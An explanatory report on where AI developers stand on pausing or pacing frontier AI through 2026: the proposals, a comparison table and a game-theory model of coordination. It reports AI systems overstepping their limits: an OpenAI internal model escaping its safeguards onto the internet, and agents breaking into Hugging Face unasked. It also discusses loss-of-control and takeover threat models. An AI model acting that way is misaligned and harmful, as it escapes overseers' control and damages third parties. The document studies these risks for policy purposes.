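# Where AI developers stand on voluntary restraint and cooperation agreements

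## What kinds of restraint have AI developers been asked to accept?

For an AI developer, restraint means delaying, limiting or withholding a model it could build or sell. OpenAI published an early promise to do this in 2018. In 2023 a think tank asked every AI laboratory to stop training its largest models for six months. The White House persuaded companies to sign voluntary safety commitments that same year, and the British and South Korean governments did so in 2024. In 2026 some of the companies themselves began asking each other and Congress for limits.

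Most of these requests concern a handful of frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text that companies accepted in Seoul, defines frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A model can therefore stop meeting the definition once rivals have passed it.

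Some requests target a model class, a group of models that share a property, such as advanced hacking ability or being open-weight, which means anyone can download and run the model's trained parameters, or "weights". Others depend on a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Under the Seoul text, companies may define thresholds by what a model can do, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use, as long as somebody can tell when a model has crossed one.

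### What the limit applies to

A developer can restrain itself by limiting training, internal use, release or access. Training is the computation that produces a model. Internal use is what the developer's own staff do with a finished model, including work on the next one. Limiting access, usually called staged access, means opening a model or some of its abilities to selected users, either before the public gets them or instead of a public release.

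Delaying training and delaying release are easy to confuse. Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first large phase of training, but The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, a report on the company's announcements of 30 November 2026, began by reporting that it had delayed the release of a new model. There was no model yet to release. If Anthropic had only delayed a release, its engineers could have gone on using the finished model inside the company.

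Internal use became a separate subject because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay published that year by Anthropic's in-house institute, which defines the term as a system that can design and develop its own successor with complete autonomy. Anthropic added that no one had reached that point. In September, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, but he was using the phrase more loosely, for AI's growing share of the work of building AI. By the developers' own account, AI is already doing some of this work but cannot yet do all of it without humans, and limits on internal use are meant to keep it from reaching that stage.

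Limits on release raise a different difficulty, because OpenAI counts release as part of its safety strategy. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), recalled that the company was once nervous about publishing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model. He now thinks the worry was misplaced, but credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing each new level of capability so that society can get used to it. On that view, a long gap between releases reduces safety as well as revenue, because the public then faces a bigger jump in capability. A developer who holds this view can still accept limits on training, but will be harder to persuade to train a model and then not release it.

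### How firmly it binds

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that control over a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Many arrangements are possible between purely voluntary and legally required restraint.

The most voluntary kind of restraint is unilateral, where a developer limits itself whatever its rivals do. Anthropic announced limits of this kind on 30 November. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic also said that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. OpenAI had already paused much of its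 training and evaluation in September, after an internal model got past its safeguards and onto the internet without permission. It said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Either company can lift its own limits at any time, and Anthropic describes the 14-day wait as an experiment.

A conditional commitment is a promise to accept a limit if named rivals verifiably accept it too. OpenAI made an early, related promise in its Charter, a statement of principles that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) dates to April 2018. OpenAI feared that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for safety. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting"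 it. The promise would typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

The promise of restraint in OpenAI's Charter is broad but loosely defined. It covers everything OpenAI does in competition with the other project. It applies when a rival is ahead and careful, whether or not that rival has accepted limits, and the Charter names no one but OpenAI to judge whether the rival qualifies. OpenAI left the rest to case-by-case agreements.

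It is unclear whether the clause still stands. In April 2026 Altman published a new set of principles without it, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. But Altman's text does not repeal or mention the Charter, and on 16 August 2026 OpenAI's website still carried the Charter with the clause intact. In the new principles, OpenAI does say it expects periods when it will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", but it does not specify what would trigger this or promise to help a competitor succeed.

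Anthropic's essay on recursive self-improvement fits the definition of a conditional commitment better. Anthropic wrote that if systems existed to verify what other companies were doing, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a prediction, not a promise, and the verification systems do not exist. Felstead therefore slightly overstates it in reading it as a market leader declaring itself ready to halt its most lucrative work. Anthropic itself listed what was missing: several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, each able to check on the rest, and someone would have to settle what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

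In a restraint agreement, two or more developers accept the same limit. Governments have twice persuaded companies to make commitments that go part of the way toward such an agreement. In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The seven companies promised to test their models before release, with outside experts taking part, and to share information about risks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft, make it easier for outsiders to report flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. Finally, they agreed to publish what their models could and could not do, study the risks to society, and apply AI to large social problems. These commitments covered how companies build and sell models, but did not require any company to refrain from building or selling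 one.

The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 went further. The British and South Korean governments secured them from 16 companies. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, highlighted the signatories' geographic spread, which included Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates as well as American firms. The companies repeated most of the White House list and also undertook to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. "In the extreme" they would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. This promise to stop covers training as well as release.

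It is the nearest thing to a restraint agreement among these early texts, and it still falls short of one. Each company draws its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and may change its approach if it explains the change in public. The 16 companies therefore accepted the same sentence and possibly 16 different limits. If one of them stops, the others need do nothing. And a signatory that trains no frontier model gives up nothing by signing. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said in the same press release that regulation would have to accompany it. (The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary too.)

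Amodei wants Congress to impose limits that would bind AI developers whether or not they agree, but as of early December 2026 these were still proposals. He asked for the government to have the power to temporarily halt development of models too powerful to contain, and for a wait of 60 to 90 days before any developer may use its latest models to train future ones. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. The Business Times judged that Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made some kind of safety legislation more likely.

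### A pause, a ban and pacing

A pause is a temporary stop to training, testing or release. The best-known request for one is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules. The institute also cited OpenAI's own statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models, and argued that this point had come.

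The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked AI developers to pause training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", a narrower request than its reputation suggests. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter did not ask anyone to give up AI research in general or to withdraw products already on sale. It suggests using the amount of computation in a training run as a practical measure of how powerful a system is. The institute's staff also guessed that the laboratories would privately like a pause and kept going because the others did. More than 30,000 people had signed the letter by its first anniversary (Aguirre, *The Pause Letter*, 2024), but no laboratory paused. Felstead gives a reason close to the institute's guess, that no laboratory could be confident the others would follow.

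In September 2025 the institute published a second statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Unlike a six-month pause, the prohibition would have no end date. It would lift only after broad scientific agreement that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and only with strong public support.

In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models of the day were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers needed to study, so the extra time would be of little use. By September 2026 he had changed his mind about slowing down, because of recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face breach. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had asked them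 to attack it. The damage was small, but the breach gave people a real example of loss of control, which had previously been only a forecast. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, urged every frontier developer to act as if the breach had happened to it.

He proposed pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Companies would take the time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes one version as a series of checkpoints. When a model reaches a given capability threshold, its developer must show that it has particular safety properties before developing it further or deploying it. If the developer never produced that evidence, a checkpoint could in principle delay the model for longer than a six-month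 pause would.

Amodei says he does not want a pause as such, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable" in his November essay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes this passage and disagrees. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, he wants research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. They disagree largely about how long safety work takes. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, more than the United States could take alone given its lead over China. If Lifland is right, the waiting periods on offer are a tiny fraction of the time needed. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing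 to pace the frontier*, supposes for argument's sake that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. At 14 days each, Anthropic's waits would add up to 84 days.

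## Where does each developer stand?

Most leading American AI developers now say that progress at the frontier should slow down in some circumstances. They disagree about what to limit and who should enforce the limit. Meta and Nvidia reject a coordinated slowdown altogether.

| Developer | What it would limit | On what condition | Who would enforce it | Latest known statement on pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
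| Anthropic | The growth of frontier capabilities, and the use of new models to build their successors | Some steps alone; the rest once the law binds every developer | The US government, auditors and outside evaluators | 30 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | How far AI may exceed people, and progress past capability thresholds | Frontier developers share the same standards | Nobody named | 30 November 2026 |
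| Google DeepMind | Release of frontier models that fail a review; if the danger grows, the pace of development | A standards body finds it necessary | An industry-funded US body under federal oversight | 30 November 2026 |
| xAI | Nothing specific | None given | Nobody named | 12 September 2026 |
| Meta | Its own models, when safety calls for it | Meta's own judgement | Meta, under pressure from customers and liability law | 15 September 2026 |
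| Microsoft | The pace of work on superintelligence | Control does not end up with a few companies | Governments, in a form not specified | Week of 30 November 2026 |
| Nvidia | Products that are not ready or not safe | The company concerned finds a problem | Each company for itself | 18 September 2026 |
| Mistral | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Leading Chinese developers | Unknown for the 2026 proposals | Unknown | Unknown | Zhipu.ai accepted the Seoul commitments in May 2024 |

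The French developer Mistral and the Chinese companies are listed as "unknown", which does not mean that they have refused anything. The lack of information about the Chinese companies matters because the most common argument against slowing down is about what Chinese developers would do.

### A staff letter and three proposals for government oversight

In July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that had 1,171 signatures by the end of the month. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They reasoned that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, that nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, and that society may therefore want to buy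 time. Society currently has no way to do so, because no company or country wants to slow down alone and nobody has the means to slow everyone down together.

Of the first twenty signatories listed, eight are from Anthropic, four from OpenAI and its foundation, four from Google, three from Meta and one from Thinking Machines, another AI developer. Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, both signed, as did Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But they signed as individuals, and the comments beside the statement are marked as personal. It is not clear that any company endorsed the letter. Anthropic came closest, since Amodei signed it and later used its phrase, with a link to it, in his September essay.

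Signatories also differed on how much developers should wait for government. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped developers would start designing ways to coordinate before the US government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop alone and that survival depended on slowing the race together.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, published a much more detailed plan on 14 July. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) described it as a watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by them. Industry would also pay for most of the new body, and the board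 would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI.

The body would set benchmark tests and treat any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model. Developers would submit these models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get around safeguards. It would update the tests about every quarter and eventually write its own secret ones, so developers could not tune their models to pass. Submission would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

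Most of this plan limits the release of models. By the time the body received a model, its developer would have finished training it and could have been using it internally for months. Only the power to coordinate a slowdown would affect earlier stages of development, and Hassabis mentioned that power in only half a sentence, without saying who would decide that a slowdown was necessary or what evidence they would need.

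According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Altman proposed in a *Financial Times* article that month an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear programmes. The United States would lead a forum that certified countries, companies and safety standards, and anyone who did not comply could lose access to frontier models and to markets. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei had asked a month earlier, in June, for mandatory testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

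All three companies had asked for some form of outside control before the autumn, and they were polite about each other's ideas. In *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, Peers lists Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya among those who praised the standards body. Palihapitiya went on to attack Amodei's plan in September.

### Amodei's three steps and the replies

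On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked for an actual slowdown. He proposed three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside assessors lasting access, close to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model.
2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
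3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it would be to check compliance.

Amodei wrote that the steps need not come strictly in that order. Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators. According to Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026), assessors such as METR, which tests AI models, would get a desk, a badge and a company laptop, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic would still hire them. Evaluators do not slow anything down by themselves, but Amodei considers them the key to verifying any later promise to slow down.

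Altman replied the same day. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, and promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI also postponed its stock-market listing to 2027, with Altman citing a focus on safety.

Hassabis posted that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work (reproduced in HotNews.ro, *După Musk și Altman, fondatorul Google DeepMind îl susține pe Dario Amodei*, 2026). He pointed back to his own standards body and did not offer to let evaluators into DeepMind. According to Infobae, Amodei would put the watchdog inside the company and on its payroll, while Hassabis would put it outside, with the government observing.

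xAI's only known position is a comment by its owner, Elon Musk, that "Dario is right". Musk did not say which part was right or commit the company to anything. A few days earlier, he had dismissed the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon as staged. Coxon had left with a public warning that the companies might lose control of what they were building. Much of the September coverage counted xAI as a supporter of restraint, which seems generous on this evidence.

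Microsoft responded on 13 September, when Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators on the condition that a handful of entities should not control superintelligence. He wanted both open and closed models to thrive, and customers to own the systems that learn from their data. Microsoft later asked for more from government. *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing* (Gao, 2026) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, said in September that companies should not create things they cannot control. By October, according to *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI* (Leong, 2026), the company's president was complaining that milk is more regulated than AI, and Nadella was calling for an emergency brake.

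Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the first head of a large developer to reject the idea in detail. In a post on 15 September, he argued that developers already have strong reasons to make their models safe, because people will not want agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for harm their systems cause. His main example was Meta's Muse model, which the company had held back for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He also backed independent evaluators, which he called standard practice. He said that Meta gives most of its computing power to products that serve people, and that other developers could do the same instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement.

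Zuckerberg's position is closer to Amodei's than the headlines suggested. He accepts outside evaluators and delays, and thinks the race to automate AI research is a mistake, but he refuses a common limit. His argument about customers has merit, but it covers harm to a model's users much better than harm to everyone else. In July, for instance, OpenAI's agents targeted Hugging Face, which was not using them. Liability law also covers people who don't use a model, but mostly by making companies pay afterwards, which is little help if the harm is as large as Amodei fears.

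### The two statements of 30 November

Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, Congress had passed nothing. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, described the period as "no new laws, no real enforcement", although the leading companies had since signed the voluntary White House Accord. Anthropic and OpenAI tried again on 30 November, within hours of each other.

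Amodei outlined a federal law with five principles: risk assessment, outside tests and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from building its own successors without people, and the pacing of frontier development in general. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), developers would have to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before selling it, and report serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that proved too dangerous. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic had volunteered in September would become compulsory for all developers. The speed limits include a waiting period before a new model may help to build the next one.

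Amodei went to Congress because, he said, "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI in the newsletter thezvi, quotes further passages in which Amodei asks for a federal law that sets a minimum, leaves states mostly free to go further, and keeps companies liable for harm even when they have complied. This law would therefore give Anthropic less protection than companies often seek when they ask for national rules.

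In OpenAI's statement, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say they want AI developers to keep competing commercially and nationally while establishing common standards for superintelligence. They propose that these standards set evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes and require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. As a first step, OpenAI published the record of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, hoping the industry would adopt it as part of a shared yardstick.

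Altman and Brockman do not say who would enforce the standards, and they mention no law, regulator or deadline. They leave it to "society" to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. This is vaguer than Altman's July proposal for an international forum with a membership test and a penalty. He may still want that forum, since the November text does not rule it out. But the statement alone gives a reluctant developer no reason to comply, whereas Amodei's law would bind one that operated in the United States.

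OpenAI and Anthropic both complain about the burden of slowing down, and each wants rules that would place the same burden on its rivals. OpenAI points to what it gave up by pausing in September and says that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial in a race this close. The two proposals could be combined, with Amodei's regulator checking OpenAI's thresholds and using them as the measure of capability it would need.

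Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to stop developing AI. Altman and Brockman think it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", although they say they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not build it safely.

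The other supporters offered few specifics. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Sina's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026), a Chinese report of his post, says he called AI regulation and governance "very important". Suleyman told Axios the same week that there was "no path forward without regulation". Neither man is known to have announced a delay to his own company's models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's plan, Google had released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. The contrast with Anthropic, which had put general release of its new frontier models on hold, is fair, although Google had promised to support a standards body and had never promised to slow down alone.

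### The case against a coordinated slowdown

Donald Trump made the argument about China most bluntly. In mid-September, he phoned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, while Huang was on stage at an investors' conference in Los Angeles discussing Amodei's essay. Huang put him on loudspeaker, and Trump told the audience that people who wanted to slow AI down were helping those who did not want it to advance, possibly including China, and that he would not let it happen. Huang agreed with him, according to Infobae's *El jefe de Nvidia rechazó frenar la IA con Trump en altavoz* (2026).

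Amodei does not want China to get there first, which is one of his reasons for rejecting a pause. He would instead slow down only as much as the American lead allows, and protect that lead in other ways. The Business Times reports that he backed three bills to tighten export restrictions on advanced American technology, including Nvidia's chips. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. That is open to some doubt, because Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If all of them took a six-week delay like Anthropic's, they would use up about 12 to 23 per cent of that lead, and they could not repeat the delay many times unless export controls also slowed China.

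Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia CEO urges AI development 'as fast as we can'* quotes Huang as saying that America should go fast "irrespective of anybody else", because its prosperity depends on technological leadership. His argument therefore does not depend on China. He also denies that speed and safety conflict. At a conference on 15 September, he said that a company that finds a product unsafe should pause and fix it, and that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can".

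*Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei addressed the worry about lost benefits at the same event. Even if AI stopped improving, he said, companies were using perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of what it could already do for them. This is a strong reply about office work but a weaker one about medicine, where the hoped-for cures may need models that do not exist yet. In the September essay, Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. He still thinks a year or two of delay is worth it if the time goes into safety, so his case rests on the size of the risk and on good use of the time.

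Some companies could not afford to follow the rules. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", in which a regulated company shapes the rules to serve its own interest. He argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large developer with one family of models can absorb, but that they make no sense for the thousands of small custom models that ordinary businesses now build. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Palihapitiya calls the plan a power play that threatens open-source development.

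Hassabis addressed the cost objection before Sacks raised it by exempting models below the frontier from his framework, so a startup with a small custom model would have no obligations. Amodei's principles could include a similar exemption, though much would depend on where Congress set the threshold. Hassabis would apply the review to open and closed frontier models alike. A company that publishes its weights cannot take them back if reviewers later find a flaw, so a review before release matters more for such a company and is also a greater burden. Safety advocates are less willing than Hassabis to exempt small models, because users can download some of them and remove the safeguards.

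Some objectors do not believe in the danger. Trump called the warnings a hoax. Huang told CBS News that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. Weeks earlier, he had said that developers who felt out of control should pace themselves. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, reads the later remark as a hardening of his position, but the two remarks are compatible because Huang has always accepted that a company may slow itself down.

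The supporters respond with their own estimates and with what has already happened. NDTV's *'Not Worth Pursuing If...'* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. That is a personal judgement, as is Huang's estimate of zero. Amodei's argument is easier to debate because it doesn't depend on anyone dying. He worries that within six to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Someone who finds extinction absurd can still think this risk justifies a delay. Amodei could be wrong about the timing, but the objectors have mostly not engaged with this argument.

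### What explains the differences?

Each company presents its position as a matter of principle, so any account of its motives is an inference from who said what and when.

A developer's place in the race only partly explains whether it supports a slowdown. In September Infobae named Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind as the makers of the most powerful models, and the heads of all four endorsed a slower pace. Meta, which was not on the list, refused to do so. Microsoft was not on the list either but supports pacing, so developers do not simply divide into leaders who want to keep their position and others who want to catch up. If Amodei is right that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the leaders also change places too often to be sure whom freezing the order would favour.

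What a company sells is a better guide to its position, and Nvidia is the clearest case. It sells chips to companies that train AI models. When those companies take longer between models, they buy fewer chips or buy them later, and Nvidia gets nothing in return. Its shares fell by about 3.4 per cent on the Monday after Amodei's September essay. Nadella's conditions also suit Microsoft, which sells customers a choice of models and gains if no single developer dominates. Meta's position is harder to explain this way. If it gives most of its computing power to consumer products, a limit on automated AI research would hold it back less than Anthropic or OpenAI, so Zuckerberg might be expected to welcome one. His stated objection is to concentrated power, and it may be sincere.

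A company's attitude to open-weight models seems to affect the conditions it attaches to restraint more than whether it supports restraint. Nadella wants room for open models and supports pacing. Hassabis wants open-source representatives on his board and has proposed a body with the power to coordinate a slowdown. Palihapitiya, a technology investor who does not run a frontier developer, praised Hassabis's plan and attacked Amodei's. The exemption for smaller models may explain why, but neither report gives his reasons in enough detail to be sure.

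Of the possible explanations, Anthropic's stock-market listing has the least support. The company went public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and Amodei announced a training delay 11 days later. The shares rose by more than 10 per cent that day, but they were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise shows little about what investors think of restraint. The bigger problem with this explanation is that Amodei was already asking for mandatory testing in June and a slower pace in September, when Anthropic was still private. OpenAI also asks for limits, though it has put off its own listing, and Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia disagree with one another, though all four are listed.

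Staff pressure fits the timing much better. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the week leading up to Amodei's September essay. Pachocki signed the July letter, then published an essay in favour of a coordinated slowdown, and Altman endorsed pacing soon after. Axios reported just before Thanksgiving that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei's November essay followed within days and confirmed part of that report. None of this proves that the staff changed their leaders' minds. Amodei signed the July letter himself, and the same incidents probably alarmed everyone at once. Meta's chief scientist and its director of alignment also signed, but Zuckerberg still rejected a slowdown. This did not directly contradict the letter, which asked for the tools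 to slow down rather than an actual slowdown. If staff pressure matters, it matters most where researchers are hard to replace and care a great deal about safety, and Anthropic has recruited such researchers. Amodei says that many of its thousands of recruits came because of some responsible practice the company was known for.

### Would Anthropic want a pause that bound everyone?

Mowshowitz noticed that Amodei's phrase "infeasible and undesirable" doesn't make clear why a pause would be undesirable. It might be undesirable only because it is infeasible, since Americans would stop, China would not, and China would end up ahead. Or it might be undesirable even if every developer in the world took part. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties.

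Amodei's three grounds point towards the second reading. His fear of authoritarian states would disappear if their developers stopped too, but the loss of benefits and his belief that developers can build AI safely would remain. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would oppose even a universal pause, and complains that Amodei has not explained why he is so confident about safety, or how Anthropic would notice if it were wrong.

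In its essay on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if its rivals verifiably did the same. Anthropic therefore seems willing to accept a temporary pause that binds everyone, though its statement is only a forecast of its own behaviour. It probably would not accept an indefinite pause. It is unclear how long a "temporary" pause could last if the safety work took ten years instead of two.

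## Why does a developer that wants to slow down not do so alone?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), opens with this exchange and asks why coordination is so hard when both men say they want it.

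A developer that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and its place at the frontier. Its rivals carry on, so the danger falls only partly. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) calls this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each party believes it will do better by not cooperating.

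### A worked example

Suppose two developers must each choose whether to hold back its next model for safety work or race ahead with it. The payoffs below are made up for illustration and stand for everything a developer cares about, including its profits and its own survival.

| What the developer does | Payoff if the rival holds | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | 3 | 0 |
| Races, in a Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 1 |
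| Races, in a Stag Hunt | 2 | 1 |

Each developer gets 3 if both hold and 1 if both race, so both would rather hold together than race together. A developer that holds while its rival races gets 0, because it loses business and still faces the danger from the rival's model. The difficulty of the problem depends on how much a developer gains by racing while its rival holds.

If a developer gets 4 by racing while its rival holds, the two are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Racing gets a developer 4 instead of 3 when its rival holds, and 1 instead of 0 when its rival races. Racing is better either way, so both race and get 1 each. Trust doesn't help, since even a developer certain its rival will hold does better by racing.

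If racing against a rival that holds is worth only 2, perhaps because the developer fears an accident with its own model, the game is a Stag Hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. Let p be the probability that the rival holds. Holding is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding is better when p is above one half. Each developer therefore does what it expects the other to do, and if both expect a race, both will race even though neither wants to.

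Inspection can make holding stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the developers agree to hold, and an inspector catches cheating with probability d and imposes a penalty L. Cheating on a rival that holds is then worth 4 − dL, compared with 3 for holding, so both will keep the agreement if dL is at least 1. The penalty must be at least 2 if the inspector catches half of all cheating, and at least 10 if the inspector catches a tenth. If a developer breaks a voluntary promise, L is the damage to its reputation.

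Cooperation in the Stag Hunt becomes harder as the number of rivals grows. Suppose that a developer that holds gets 3 if every rival also holds, and 0 if any of them races. If each of n rivals holds with an independent probability of 0.9, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9ⁿ. With six rivals this is about 0.53, and holding is still slightly better, but with seven it is about 0.48, and racing is better. Real developers' choices are not independent, because developers watch each other and answer to some of the same governments. If all seven rivals always made the same choice, the chance that they all hold would stay at 0.9. A public agreement or a law is valuable partly because it gives each developer a reason to expect the same behaviour from all its rivals.

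### What makes cooperation easier?

Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI in 2019, listed five conditions under which a company is more likely to cooperate. Each one changes a number in the game above:

- High trust: the company is more confident that others will cooperate, which raises p.
- Shared upside: cooperating together is worth more (the 3).
- Low exposure: cooperating alone costs less (the 0).
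- Low advantage: exploiting a cooperative rival pays less (the 4 or the 2).
- Shared downside: it is worse for everyone if nobody cooperates (the 1).

Developers need less confidence in each other to hold back if they expect racing together to turn out worse. In the Stag Hunt, if developers valued racing together at only 0.25 instead of 1, each would need to be only 20 per cent confident that its rival would hold, instead of 50 per cent, before holding became the better choice. This is one reason incidents such as the Hugging Face breach may matter more than arguments.

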